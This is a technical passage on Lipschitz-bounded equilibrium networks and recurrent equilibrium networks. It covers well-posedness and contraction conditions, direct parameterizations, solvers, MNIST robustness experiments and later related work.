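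For ReLU networks, however, the multiplier Λ adds no new functions. ReLU commutes with positive scaling, so one can replace z with Λ^(1/2)z and W with Λ^(1/2)WΛ^(−1/2), and adjust the input and output weights to keep the output the same. The rescaled network satisfies the unweighted condition. In the chain, α = 16 turns the weight of 4 into a weight of 1. The multiplier adds functions only for activations such as tanh, which don't commute with positive scaling.

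### Why the solution is unique and the bound holds

Suppose z and z′ both solve the equation for the same input. Write Δz for their difference and Δv = WΔz for the difference in what enters the activations. The slope constraint from the 2019 matrix inequality gives (Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz ≥ 0. Substituting Δv = WΔz gives

(Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz = −½Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz,

which is negative unless Δz = 0. The two solutions must therefore coincide.

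The Lipschitz bound needs a stronger condition that includes the input and output weights:

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)CᵀC − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ ≻ 0.

Now let the inputs differ by Δx, so that WΔz = Δv − UΔx and Δy = CΔz. Multiplying the matrix from both sides by Δz and rearranging gives

(1/γ)‖Δy‖² + (1/γ)‖UᵀΛΔz‖² ≤ 2ΔxᵀUᵀΛΔz − 2(Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz.

The slope constraint makes the last term at most zero, so it can be dropped. The remaining term on the right is at most γ‖Δx‖² + (1/γ)‖UᵀΛΔz‖², because the square of √γ·Δx − UᵀΛΔz/√γ cannot be negative. Cancelling the common term leaves ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖.

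For a feedforward network, this is the 2019 inequality made strict, with Λ rescaled. Any network that satisfies the well-posedness condition also satisfies the stronger one for a large enough γ, so every such network has a finite Lipschitz bound.

### Why a solution exists

Revay and colleagues give two existence proofs, one using convex optimization and one using a differential equation. As printed, both proofs have a gap when ΛW is not symmetric, but the theorem is true.

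The optimization proof starts from a fact about activations. A function σ is slope-restricted exactly when there is a convex function f such that σ(v) is the number z that minimizes ½(z − v)² + f(z). For ReLU, f is zero on the nonnegative numbers and infinite elsewhere, so σ(v) is the nonnegative number closest to v. The equilibrium equation then becomes

0 ∈ (I − W)z − Ux − b + ∂f(z),

where ∂f(z) is the slope of f for each neuron, or the set of possible slopes at a kink. Revay and colleagues identify the solution with the minimizer of

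J(z) = ½zᵀΛ(I − W)z − zᵀΛ(Ux + b) + Σᵢ λᵢf(zᵢ).

The well-posedness condition makes J strongly convex, so J has exactly one minimizer. But the gradient of a quadratic function depends only on the symmetric part of its matrix, so the minimizer is guaranteed to be the equilibrium only if ΛW is symmetric. ΛW is never symmetric in the two-neuron chain. With ReLU activations and Ux + b = (0, 1), the chain's equilibrium is (4, 1), while the minimizer of J for α = 8 is (4, 2).

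Winston and Kolter's monotone operator framework doesn't need symmetry. An operator F is strongly monotone if (F(z) − F(z′))ᵀ(z − z′) ≥ m‖z − z′‖² for some m > 0. Gradients of strongly convex functions have this property, but so do some operators that are not gradients. The lecture notes *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) illustrate the difference for monotone operators in general with a flow that circles its fixed point, so the fixed point is not a minimum.

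Their argument carries over to the weighted condition if lengths are measured by ‖z‖_Λ = √(zᵀΛz). Consider the damped step

T(z) = σ_α(z − α[(I − W)z − Ux − b]),

where σ_α is the activation obtained by replacing f with αf. For ReLU, σ_α is ReLU itself. The fixed points of T are exactly the solutions of the equilibrium equation. Let m be the strong monotonicity constant of I − W in the weighted length and L its Lipschitz constant. Since σ_α never increases distances, one step multiplies the squared distance between two points by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L². This factor is below 1 whenever 0 < α < 2m/L², and a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point.

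The other proof treats the network as the resting state of a dynamical system,

dv/dt = −v + Wσ(v) + Ux + b.

If v is at rest, then z = σ(v) solves the equilibrium equation. A contracting system with constant input has exactly one resting state, so it would be enough to show that the system governing v is contracting. Revay and colleagues reduce this to a frequency inequality of the kind Yakubovich and Kalman studied, but their proof of the inequality omits an imaginary part that is zero only when ΛW is symmetric.

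The omission matters for W = [0, 3; −3, 0], in which one neuron excites the other and is inhibited by it. Here W + Wᵀ = 0, so the well-posedness condition holds with Λ = I. With ReLU activations, a constant contraction metric P = [p, q; q, r] would need 4(pr − q²) to exceed both 9p² and 9r², which is impossible. The proof can easily be repaired by using dz/dt = T(z) − z instead, which is contracting because T shrinks distances. Research published in 2026 gives sharper conditions for the original equation.

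### Computing the weights from free parameters

The direct parameterization of well-posed networks is

W = I − Ψ(VᵀV + εI + S).

Here V is any square matrix, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with entries exp(dᵢ) for any real numbers dᵢ, S = N − Nᵀ for any square matrix N, and ε is a small positive constant. Choosing Λ = Ψ⁻¹ gives Λ(I − W) = VᵀV + εI + S. Adding the transpose cancels S and leaves 2VᵀV + 2εI, which is positive definite, so the condition always holds. Setting Ψ = I gives Winston and Kolter's parameterization.

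The formula can produce every W that satisfies the condition with some Λ. For any such pair, Λ(I − W) is the sum of a symmetric positive definite matrix and a skew-symmetric matrix, which serves as S. Multiplying Λ by a large enough number makes the symmetric part exceed εI, and the remainder can then be factored as VᵀV. The formula can therefore represent every feedforward network, though training will usually produce a W with loops.

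For a prescribed bound γ, the matrices U and C are also free, and W becomes

W = I − Ψ((1/2γ)CᵀC + (1/2γ)Ψ⁻¹UUᵀΨ⁻¹ + VᵀV + εI + S).

The two new terms cancel the two that the Lipschitz condition subtracts. The same splitting argument shows that every network satisfying the condition has this form for a small enough ε. A fixed ε excludes some networks very close to the boundary, and rescaling Λ can no longer include them because Λ now appears both linearly and quadratically.

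Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro's 2003 method for solving large semidefinite programs is also based on writing a positive semidefinite matrix as VᵀV to remove a constraint. The unknown in a semidefinite program is a positive semidefinite matrix X subject to linear equations. The method replaces X with RRᵀ, where R has far fewer columns than rows. This removes the semidefinite constraint and greatly reduces the number of unknowns, but the linear equations remain and the problem is no longer convex.

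LBENs instead use a square factor, so they don't exclude any solutions by limiting the rank. Their formula solves for W, so there are no leftover equations to satisfy. Giving up convexity matters little here, since the training loss of a neural network is not convex anyway. The factorization also makes the gradient with respect to V zero at V = 0, whatever the data, so training should not start there.

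### Solving the equation and differentiating the solution

The obvious algorithm starts at z = 0 and repeatedly applies z ← σ(Wz + Ux + b), but it may not converge even when the network is well-posed. For the pair with weights 3 and −3, ReLU activations and Ux + b = (1, 10), the solution is (3.1, 0.7), while the iteration ends up cycling through (22, 0), (1, 0), (1, 7) and (22, 7). Repeating the damped step T with α = 0.1 converges from any starting point, and each step reduces the distance to the solution by at least 5%.

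This damped iteration is an example of operator splitting, which handles the linear part and the activation in separate steps. Its weakness is the limit on α. In one of Winston and Kolter's trained networks it failed to converge for α above 0.125, and L grew during training, which tightens the limit. They preferred Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which keeps an auxiliary vector u and repeats four steps:

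1. Set p = 2z − u.
2. Solve (I + α(I − W))q = p + α(Ux + b) for q.
3. Set u = 2q − p.
4. Set z = σ_α(u).

This converges for every α > 0, usually in fewer iterations, but it requires inverting an n × n matrix each time the weights change. A batch of inputs can share the inverse. Revay and colleagues also propose using FISTA, an accelerated method that needs no inverse. Its standard convergence proof assumes a minimization problem, so it doesn't cover networks in which ΛW is not symmetric.

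All these solvers stop at some tolerance, while the Lipschitz bound applies to the exact solution. If each computed output can be off by up to e, two computed outputs may differ by up to γ‖Δx‖ + 2e.

Training also needs the derivative of z with respect to the weights. Storing every solver iteration and differentiating through all of them would use a lot of memory. The implicit function theorem makes this unnecessary. Let J be the diagonal matrix of activation slopes at the solution. Differentiating both sides of the equilibrium equation gives

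dz = J(W dz + r), so dz = (I − JW)⁻¹Jr,

where r is the direct change in Wz + Ux + b when a parameter changes and z is held fixed. Only the solution itself has to be stored, and the backward pass solves one linear system, for which splitting also works.

The inverse always exists, for the same reason that the solution is unique. If (I − JW)q = 0 and p = Wq, then q = Jp. Because the slopes in J lie between 0 and 1, (p − q)ᵀΛq ≥ 0. But the well-posedness condition makes this quantity negative unless q = 0, so q must be 0.

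### The 2020 experiments

Revay and colleagues trained networks with 80 hidden ReLU neurons on MNIST handwritten digits. They searched for pairs of inputs that produced large output changes, which gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. The table lists this observed constant beside the certified bound, along with the error when an attacker may change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 5.

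| Network | Test error | Error under attack | Certified bound | Observed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained equilibrium network | 2.08% | 48.75% | none | 239 |
| Winston and Kolter's network | 2.04% | 55.8% | not given | 7.75 |
| LBEN, no prescribed γ | 2.03% | 56.0% | not given | 9.8 |
| LBEN, γ = 5 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 5 | 2.912 |
| LBEN, γ = 0.8 | 2.59% | 17.4% | 0.8 | 0.715 |
| LBEN, γ = 0.2 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 0.2 | 0.184 |

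For γ = 0.8, the observed constant is 89% of the bound, so the bound can be at most about 12% too large. The observed sensitivity was more than 300 times lower than that of the unconstrained network, while the test error was half a percentage point higher. The network of Winston and Kolter and the LBEN without a prescribed γ performed almost identically, which is unsurprising because the two can represent the same functions with ReLU activations.

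The attack results are weaker evidence than the bounds. Revay and colleagues used a fast gradient method, which relies on the gradient at the original image and can miss the worst perturbation. The unconstrained network had a lower error under attack than Winston and Kolter's network, although its observed Lipschitz constant was 239 and theirs was 7.75. For perturbations of up to 10, the unconstrained network's error was 77.9%, slightly below the 80.1% of the LBEN with γ = 0.8.

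The bound added almost nothing to training time. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, took 14.8 seconds for the network with γ = 5, 14.4 seconds for Winston and Kolter's and 16.1 seconds for the unconstrained one. Pauli and colleagues' method had slowed training about 45-fold.

A convolutional version gave a looser bound on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With γ = 2, the observed Lipschitz constant was 0.8, or 40% of the bound, and test error was 22.75%. Winston and Kolter's network had a lower test error of 19.5% but an observed constant of 8.3. Revay and colleagues suggest that the restricted multipliers they used for convolutions may explain the looser bound. A weak search for the worst input pair could also widen the gap.

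### Later work on implicit networks

*Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju et al., 2021) showed that Winston and Kolter's networks already have a simple Lipschitz bound that depends on m, the strong monotonicity constant. For example, the definition of strong monotonicity gives m‖Δz‖² ≤ ΔzᵀUΔx, so the output changes by at most ‖C‖·‖U‖/m times the change in input. This bound is easier to compute than the LBEN condition, but like the product of spectral norms, it uses the worst-case direction for U and C separately.

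Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, changed the norm. A Euclidean bound is a poor description of an attack that changes every pixel slightly. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes by 0.01, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is 0.28, which is 28 times the change in any one pixel. Their networks, called NEMON, measure a perturbation by its largest entry, the ℓ∞ norm. The well-posedness condition is

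wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |wᵢⱼ|ηⱼ/ηᵢ < 1 for every neuron i,

with positive weights ηᵢ. The two-neuron chain satisfies it when η₁ > 4η₂. Only the off-diagonal entries lose their signs, so strong self-inhibition is allowed.

LBENs already cover every well-posed network that meets this condition. The argument used for |W| proves this when only the off-diagonal entries are replaced with their absolute values, and it supplies a suitable Λ. LBENs also cover networks that fail the condition, such as the pair with weights 3 and −3, which would need both η₁ > 3η₂ and η₂ > 3η₁. The benefits of NEMON are a direct bound in the ℓ∞ norm and a damped iteration with an explicit step size and convergence rate.

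NEMON also has a direct parameterization when all ηᵢ are equal. It starts with any square matrix T, subtracts from each diagonal entry the sum of the absolute values in its row, and adds a constant below 1 to the diagonal. This guarantees a unique solution but not a chosen Lipschitz bound. Jafarpour and colleagues instead use a penalty to encourage a low bound. On MNIST, with 100 hidden neurons, NEMON reached 97.72% accuracy, against 97.62% for Winston and Kolter's network and 97.21% for El Ghaoui and colleagues'. A small penalty lowered NEMON's ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound by two orders of magnitude.

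NEMON also had better certified robustness than Winston and Kolter's network on CIFAR-10, but the comparison favoured NEMON. Jafarpour and colleagues obtained the other network's ℓ∞ bound by multiplying a Euclidean bound by the square root of the number of input values, a factor of about 55. They did not compare NEMON with LBENs.

Later papers also use the well-posedness results for other purposes. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) constructs invertible networks whose inverse is an equilibrium network, and uses the LBEN theorem to prove that the inverse is well-posed. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) applies the eigenvalue condition on |W| to networks that control a physical system, and uses the row-sum version of the condition for training. Several later Lipschitz-bounded layers are special cases of LBENs, and recurrent equilibrium networks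 solve an equation of the same form at every time step.

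## Recurrent equilibrium networks (2021)

In the recurrent network that Revay and colleagues proposed in 2020, each activation depended on the state and the input but not on the other activations. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which they introduced a year later, lets the activations depend on one another. This makes the model more flexible and removes the obstacle that had prevented a direct parameterization of the earlier model.

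Revay and colleagues define the model by

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂u(t) + bₓ,

v(t) = C₁x(t) + D₁₁w(t) + D₁₂u(t) + bᵥ,

y(t) = C₂x(t) + D₂₁w(t) + D₂₂u(t) + b_y,

w(t) = σ(v(t)).

Here x holds n states, and v and w hold the inputs and outputs of q neurons. The first three equations form a linear dynamical system, and the fourth closes a loop around it, so a REN is a Lur'e system with an external input and output. The matrix D₁₁ connects the neurons within a single time step. Substituting v into the last equation gives

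w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + bᵥ),

which is the equation of an equilibrium network. With D₁₁ = 0 the neurons form a single hidden layer, as in the 2020 model. With no states, only an LBEN is left.

The drawback is that running the model requires solving this equation at every time step. The splitting methods for LBENs solve it, and the derivatives for training again come from the implicit function theorem.

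### The contraction condition

Take two copies of the model with the same input and different initial states. Write Δx, Δv and Δw for the differences at time t, and Δx₊ for the state difference one step later. The input and the biases cancel, which leaves

Δx₊ = AΔx + B₁Δw, Δv = C₁Δx + D₁₁Δw.

The model contracts if V = ΔxᵀPΔx shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, for some fixed P ≻ 0. The slope constraint says that

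Γ = 2(Δv − Δw)ᵀΛΔw ≥ 0

for any positive diagonal Λ. It is therefore enough that V − V₊ > Γ whenever Δx and Δw are not both zero, where V₊ is the value of V one step later. Substituting the two linear equations turns this into a matrix inequality:

[P, −C₁ᵀΛ; −ΛC₁, W] − [A, B₁]ᵀP[A, B₁] ≻ 0, where W = 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ.

(The printed proof gives Γ the wrong sign, but the condition is correct.)

Because the inequality is strict, it still holds for some α < 1 when α²P replaces P in the upper left block. Then V₊ ≤ α²V, so the distance between the two states after t steps is at most Kαᵗ times its initial value, where K is the square root of the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

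The same inequality also makes the equilibrium equation well-posed. Its lower right block gives W ≻ B₁ᵀPB₁ ⪰ 0, and W ≻ 0 is the condition for a well-posed LBEN. D₁₁ therefore needs no separate constraint.

### Gain, passivity and other input-output bounds

Now let the inputs differ as well. An incremental IQC uses three matrices Q, S and R to define a quadratic function of the output and input differences,

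s = ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔuᵀSΔy + ΔuᵀRΔu.

The model satisfies the IQC if the sum of s from time 0 to every time T is at least −d, where d depends only on the two initial states and is zero when they coincide. Different choices of the matrices give familiar properties. The table lists the resulting inequalities for equal initial states.

| Property | Q | S | R | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound γ | −I/γ | 0 | γI | Σ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ²Σ‖Δu‖² |
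| Incremental input passivity | 0 | I | −2νI | ΣΔuᵀΔy ≥ νΣ‖Δu‖² |
| Incremental output passivity | −2ρI | I | 0 | ΣΔuᵀΔy ≥ ρΣ‖Δy‖² |

The proof needs one more term than before. Suppose that V − V₊ − Γ + s > 0 for all nonzero (Δx, Δw, Δu). Then V₊ − V < s, because Γ is nonnegative. Adding this up over time shows that the sum of s is at least −V(0), so V(0) can serve as d. In matrix form, the requirement is

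[P, −C₁ᵀΛ, C₂ᵀSᵀ; −ΛC₁, W, D₂₁ᵀSᵀ − ΛD₁₂; SC₂, SD₂₁ − D₁₂ᵀΛ, R + SD₂₂ + D₂₂ᵀSᵀ] − [A, B₁, B₂]ᵀP[A, B₁, B₂] + [C₂, D₂₁, D₂₂]ᵀQ[C₂, D₂₁, D₂₂] ≻ 0.

Revay and colleagues assume Q ⪯ 0, which holds in all three cases in the table (with ρ ≥ 0). Setting Δu = 0 in the inequality then gives V₊ < V + ΔyᵀQΔy ≤ V, so any REN that satisfies the inequality is also contracting.

### From products of unknowns to an LMI

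Both conditions are easy to check for a given model, because they are linear in P and Λ once the weights are fixed. In training, the weights are also unknown, and the conditions are not jointly convex in the weights, P and Λ because they contain the products ΛC₁, ΛD₁₁ and AᵀPA.

The remedy combines the implicit form used for stable linear models with the change of variables used for Lipschitz-bounded layers. Multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the equation for v by Λ:

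Ex(t+1) = Fx(t) + B̃₁w(t) + B̃₂u(t) + …, Λv(t) = C̃₁x(t) + D̃₁₁w(t) + D̃₁₂u(t) + ….

Here F = EA, B̃₁ = EB₁, C̃₁ = ΛC₁, D̃₁₁ = ΛD₁₁, and so on. The model itself has not changed, but each product with Λ is now a single unknown. To deal with AᵀPA, look for P in the form EᵀP̃⁻¹E, where P̃ ≻ 0 is a new unknown. Then AᵀPA = FᵀP̃⁻¹F, and the contraction condition becomes

[EᵀP̃⁻¹E, −C̃₁ᵀ; −C̃₁, W] − [F, B̃₁]ᵀP̃⁻¹[F, B̃₁] ≻ 0, where W = 2Λ − D̃₁₁ − D̃₁₁ᵀ.

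Only the upper left block still causes trouble. Expanding the square (E − P̃)ᵀP̃⁻¹(E − P̃), as Tobenkin and colleagues did for their implicit models, gives

EᵀP̃⁻¹E ⪰ E + Eᵀ − P̃.

Replacing the block with the right-hand side makes the condition stricter and removes the last non-convex term. A standard fact about block matrices, the Schur complement, then moves P̃⁻¹ out of the formula. It says that [M, Nᵀ; N, P̃] ≻ 0 holds exactly when P̃ ≻ 0 and M − NᵀP̃⁻¹N ≻ 0. The result is an LMI:

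[E + Eᵀ − P̃, −C̃₁ᵀ, Fᵀ; −C̃₁, W, B̃₁ᵀ; F, B̃₁, P̃] ≻ 0.

The stricter condition excludes no models, because if a REN satisfies the original condition with some P, choosing E = P̃ = P makes the replacement term equal to the original one. The tutorial by Manchester and colleagues arranges the blocks differently and measures differences with P̃ itself, but its LMI describes the same set of models.

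The same steps work for the general IQC. There, Q ⪯ 0 also makes the term with C₂, D₂₁ and D₂₂ concave, which keeps the set of allowed parameters convex.

### Computing a contracting model from free parameters

The 2020 model had no direct parameterization because its middle block, 2Λ, had to be diagonal. In the 2021 model, the matrix D̃₁₁ accounts for the off-diagonal entries, so the left-hand side of the LMI can be any positive definite matrix. The direct parameterization computes the weights from free matrices X, Y₁ and Y₂ and a free vector g as follows.

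1. Form H = XᵀX + εI, where X has 2n + q rows and columns and ε is a small positive constant. Partition H into three block rows and columns of sizes n, q and n.
2. Read off F = H₃₁, B̃₁ = H₃₂, P̃ = H₃₃ and C̃₁ = −H₂₁.
3. Set E = ½(H₁₁ + P̃ + Y₁ − Y₁ᵀ).
4. Set Λ = diag(exp gᵢ) and D̃₁₁ = Λ − ½(H₂₂ + Y₂ − Y₂ᵀ).
5. Recover A = E⁻¹F, B₁ = E⁻¹B̃₁, C₁ = Λ⁻¹C̃₁ and D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹D̃₁₁.

The remaining weights and all the biases are free, because they do not affect contraction.

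The skew parts cancel, as they do for LBENs, so E + Eᵀ − P̃ = H₁₁ and 2Λ − D̃₁₁ − D̃₁₁ᵀ = H₂₂. The LMI matrix is therefore H, which is positive definite for every X. The symmetric part of E is ½(H₁₁ + H₃₃), which is also positive definite, so E is always invertible.

A designer can prescribe how fast the model contracts. Replacing P̃ with P̃/α² in step 3 guarantees that distances, measured with P, shrink to at most α times their previous value at each step. Revay and colleagues print 1/α in place of 1/α², which guarantees only a factor of √α. They note that α can also be above 1, which gives models that may expand slowly.

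The parameterization has many more parameters than the model itself. For one benchmark, Revay and colleagues trained RENs with 75 states and 150 neurons. At this size, X has 300² = 90,000 entries, while A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁ together have at most 225² = 50,625.

### One state and one neuron

With n = q = 1, each block of H is a single number. Take

H = [2, −0.5, 0.6; −0.5, 2, 0.4; 0.6, 0.4, 1],

which is positive definite, with determinant 2.47. Set g = 0. The skew parts are zero, as they must be for single numbers.

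Step 2 gives F = 0.6, B̃₁ = 0.4, P̃ = 1 and C̃₁ = 0.5. Step 3 gives E = ½(2 + 1) = 1.5, so A = 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 and B₁ = 0.4/1.5 ≈ 0.267. In step 4, Λ = 1 and D̃₁₁ = 1 − ½·2 = 0, so C₁ = 0.5. Without biases, the model is

x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + 0.267σ(0.5x(t) + D₁₂u(t)) + B₂u(t).

The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, so the slope of the next state with respect to the current one lies between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.267·0.5 ≈ 0.533. The difference between two states therefore shrinks to at most 53.3% of its size at each step, whatever the input.

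With P = E²/P̃ = 2.25 and Λ = 1, the smallest α for which the matrix condition holds is about 0.541, slightly above the exact worst case of 0.533. With the same P and Λ = 0.64, the condition gives the exact value. A poor choice of the multiplier Λ therefore loosens the guarantee without changing the model.

Choosing a different g gives the neuron a connection to itself. Λ = 2 with the same H gives D̃₁₁ = 1, so D₁₁ = 0.5 and C₁ = 0.25. The neuron's output w now satisfies w = σ(0.25x + 0.5w + D₁₂u). If σ has slope s at the solution, w changes with x at the rate 0.25s/(1 − 0.5s), which rises from 0 to 0.5 as s goes from 0 to 1. The slope of the state map therefore stays between 0.4 and 0.533. With ReLU, the new neuron is the same function of the state as the old one, but with tanh it has a different shape.

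### Prescribing a Lipschitz bound

Every contracting REN has some finite Lipschitz bound, but it may be very large. To impose a chosen γ, Revay and colleagues eliminate Δu from the matrix inequality with another Schur complement. If the input has no direct path to the output, meaning D₂₂ = 0, the condition becomes

H ≻ (1/γ)G₁G₁ᵀ + (1/γ)G₂G₂ᵀ,

where H is again the matrix of the contraction LMI. The block columns are G₁ = [0; −D̃₁₂; B̃₂], which describes how the input reaches the neurons and the state, and G₂ = [C₂ᵀ; D₂₁ᵀ; 0], which describes how they reach the output. With no states, this is the LBEN condition.

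The change to the algorithm is small. The weights B̃₂, D̃₁₂, C₂ and D₂₁ remain free, and step 1 becomes

H = XᵀX + εI + (1/γ)G₁G₁ᵀ + (1/γ)G₂G₂ᵀ.

The other steps stay the same. Both extra terms shrink as γ grows, so any contracting REN meets the condition once γ is large enough. This proves the statement about finite bounds.

In the implicit form, different parameter values can describe the same model but satisfy the condition for different ranges of γ, as the one-neuron example shows. Suppose the output is the state and the input enters the state directly, with B₂ = 1 and D₁₂ = 0. The state map has slope at most 8/15, so the incremental gain is at most 1/(1 − 8/15) = 15/7, or about 2.14. A ReLU model with a long positive constant input comes arbitrarily close to this gain. With the values E = 1.5, P̃ = 1 and Λ = 1 found above, the condition holds only for γ above about 3.66. With E = P̃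 = 1 and Λ = 8/15, which describe the same model, it holds for every γ above 15/7. Training with γ = 2.5 can therefore still produce this model, with different free parameters.

A direct path from input to output needs one more construction. The path alone must not amplify by γ or more, so D₂₂ must have a spectral norm below γ. Revay and colleagues build it with a form of the Cayley transform. From free square matrices X₃ and Y₃, whose size is the larger of the numbers of inputs and outputs, compute

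M = X₃ᵀX₃ + Y₃ − Y₃ᵀ + εI, Z = (I − M)(I + M)⁻¹,

cut Z down to the shape of D₂₂, and set D₂₂ = γZ. For a single number m > 0, the formula (1 − m)/(1 + m) always gives a result between −1 and 1. For matrices, take any nonzero vector b. Then

‖(I + M)b‖² − ‖(I − M)b‖² = 4bᵀMb > 0,

so Z shortens every vector and has norm below 1. Cutting off rows and columns cannot increase the norm.

With this D₂₂, the first extra term in H changes to G₁R₀⁻¹G₁ᵀ, where

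R₀ = γI − (1/γ)D₂₂ᵀD₂₂, G₁ = [−(1/γ)C₂ᵀD₂₂; −(1/γ)D₂₁ᵀD₂₂ − D̃₁₂; B̃₂].

The matrix R₀ represents the allowed gain that remains after accounting for the direct path, D₂₂. As D₂₂ approaches its limit, R₀⁻¹ grows, and the other paths from input to output must become weaker.

The passivity conditions in the table require a direct path (D₂₂ ≠ 0), because their counterpart of R₀ must be positive definite and would be zero or negative with D₂₂ = 0. Setting D₂₂ = νI + M meets this requirement for input passivity with index ν, and setting D₂₂ = (1/ρ)(I + M)⁻¹ meets it for output passivity with index ρ.

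### Acyclic RENs

If D₁₁ is strictly lower-triangular, each neuron receives signals only from the state, the input and lower-numbered neurons. A program can then compute the neurons one after another, without an equation solver. Revay and colleagues call such a network an acyclic REN.

Only step 4 changes. It now splits the middle block as H₂₂ = D − L − Lᵀ, where D is diagonal and L is strictly lower-triangular, and sets Λ = ½D and D̃₁₁ = L. For example, H₂₂ = [2, −0.5; −0.5, 4] gives Λ = diag(1, 2) and a single connection, from neuron 1 to neuron 2, with weight 0.5/2 = 0.25. Since H₂₂ determines both Λ and D̃₁₁, the free parameters g and Y₂ are no longer needed.

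In the 2021 benchmarks, the acyclic and general versions performed about equally well, which makes the acyclic one attractive in practice. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a method for adaptive robot control, uses acyclic RENs with a prescribed γ because their neurons can be computed one after another. However, q neurons may then need q successive steps, which suits parallel hardware poorly.

Giving a REN prescribed layers requires more than making it acyclic. In a chain where neuron 1 feeds neuron 2 and neuron 2 feeds neuron 3, the direct connection from 1 to 3 must be zero. This requirement can be added to the LMI as a convex constraint, but XᵀX has a zero in the right place only if the corresponding two columns of X are orthogonal. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) name this difficulty and the repeated equation solving as the main limits of RENs. Their faster variant sets D₁₁ = 0 and replaces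 the activations with a separate Lipschitz-bounded network.

### What the model class contains

Setting some of the matrices to zero turns a REN into older kinds of model. With B₁ = 0 and C₁ = 0, the state evolves linearly, and every stable linear system satisfies the contraction condition. With A = 0, B₁ = I and D₁₁ = 0, the model is an ordinary recurrent network, x(t+1) = σ(C₁x(t) + D₁₂u(t) + bᵥ). Choosing P = Λ = I reduces the condition to

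[I, −C₁ᵀ; −C₁, I] ≻ 0,

which holds exactly when C₁ has a spectral norm below 1. This is a common, rather restrictive way to make a recurrent network stable, and RENs include all the networks it allows. The 2020 model already included them, along with a larger family of recurrent networks that contract with respect to a diagonal P.

Engineers often model a nonlinear process as a linear system joined to a fixed nonlinear function. The linear system comes first in a Wiener model, and the function comes first in a Hammerstein model. A REN gives a Wiener model when B₁ = 0 and C₂ = 0, since the neurons then depend on the state without affecting it. It gives a Hammerstein model when B₂ = 0 and C₁ = 0, since the input then reaches the state only through the neurons. In both cases the contraction condition holds whenever the linear part is stable and the equilibrium network is well-posed, because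 P can be multiplied by a large enough number for the Wiener model or a small enough one for the Hammerstein model.

A special Wiener model has a state that stores the last N inputs, shifting them by one place at each step. Its output can be any function of those inputs that an equilibrium network can compute. In *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) use this case to prove that RENs can approximate any contracting system with a finite Lipschitz bound, provided the activation is not a polynomial. For any limit on input size and any tolerance, some REN matches the system to within that tolerance at all times, for all inputs within the limit.

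The proof first shows that the influence of past inputs on such a system fades geometrically, a property called fading memory. A theorem by Stephen Boyd and Leon Chua then implies that a function of finitely many recent inputs can approximate the system, and a large enough equilibrium network can approximate that function. *State-space fading memory* (2026) shows that the Boyd–Chua theorems also cover incrementally input-to-state stable models, in which the difference between two states is bounded by a decaying term that depends on their initial difference plus a term that depends on the input differences.

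The result guarantees that a suitable REN exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it. For x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + u(t), a model that stores past inputs needs 459 of them to keep the error below 1% of the largest possible output, while a REN with one state represents the system exactly. The theorem also doesn't bound the Lipschitz constant of the approximating REN, so it does not show how well a REN can approximate a system when γ is prescribed.

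*State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) studies how to remove states from a REN while keeping its guarantees. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) constructs RENs whose inverses also have a Lipschitz bound and are RENs of the same kind.

### Random stable models

A direct parameterization supplies random contracting models, which are useful for echo state networks, where the dynamics are random and fixed and training adjusts only the output. These networks require a form of stability called the echo state property. The usual test for it checks for contraction with respect to a diagonal matrix P, so random RENs come from a larger set than the models that pass this test.

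Fitting such a model takes no gradient descent. The user draws X, Y₁, Y₂, B̃₂ and D̃₁₂, computes the dynamics from them, runs the model on the recorded inputs and stores x and w at each step. The output C₂x + D₂₁w + D₂₂u + b_y is linear in the remaining weights, so ordinary least squares finds their best values. The fitted model is still contracting because none of these weights affects the state. However, it generally does not satisfy a prescribed bound γ, because whether that bound holds depends on C₂, D₂₁ and D₂₂.

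Randomly sampled models are guaranteed to be stable, but they may behave much alike. In a control example with n = 50 states and q = 500 neurons, Revay and colleagues drew the entries of X with variance 4/(2n + q). The diagonal entries of XᵀX are then close to 4, and the off-diagonal entries are close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. With Y₁ = 0, a rough estimate from random matrix theory gives the largest eigenvalue of A a magnitude of about 0.3. The linear part of a typical sample therefore has a memory of only a few steps, so a task that needs a longer memory needs a different sampling distribution.

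### Complete for the condition, sufficient for contraction

Barbara and colleagues describe the direct parameterization as surjective (complete). For contraction, this means it reaches every REN that satisfies the matrix inequality for some P and Λ. For any such REN, we can set E = P̃ = P and form the LMI matrix H. Multiplying E, F, P̃, Λ and the other implicit weights by the same large number leaves the model unchanged and makes H exceed εI, so a suitable X exists. The acyclic version likewise reaches every acyclic REN in the set. With a prescribed γ, a fixed ε excludes some models near the boundary, as it does for LBENs.

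The matrix inequality itself is only sufficient for contraction. One reason is that it must hold for every combination of slopes between 0 and 1. Consider

x(t+1) = 2ReLU(x(t)) − 1.5ReLU(x(t)).

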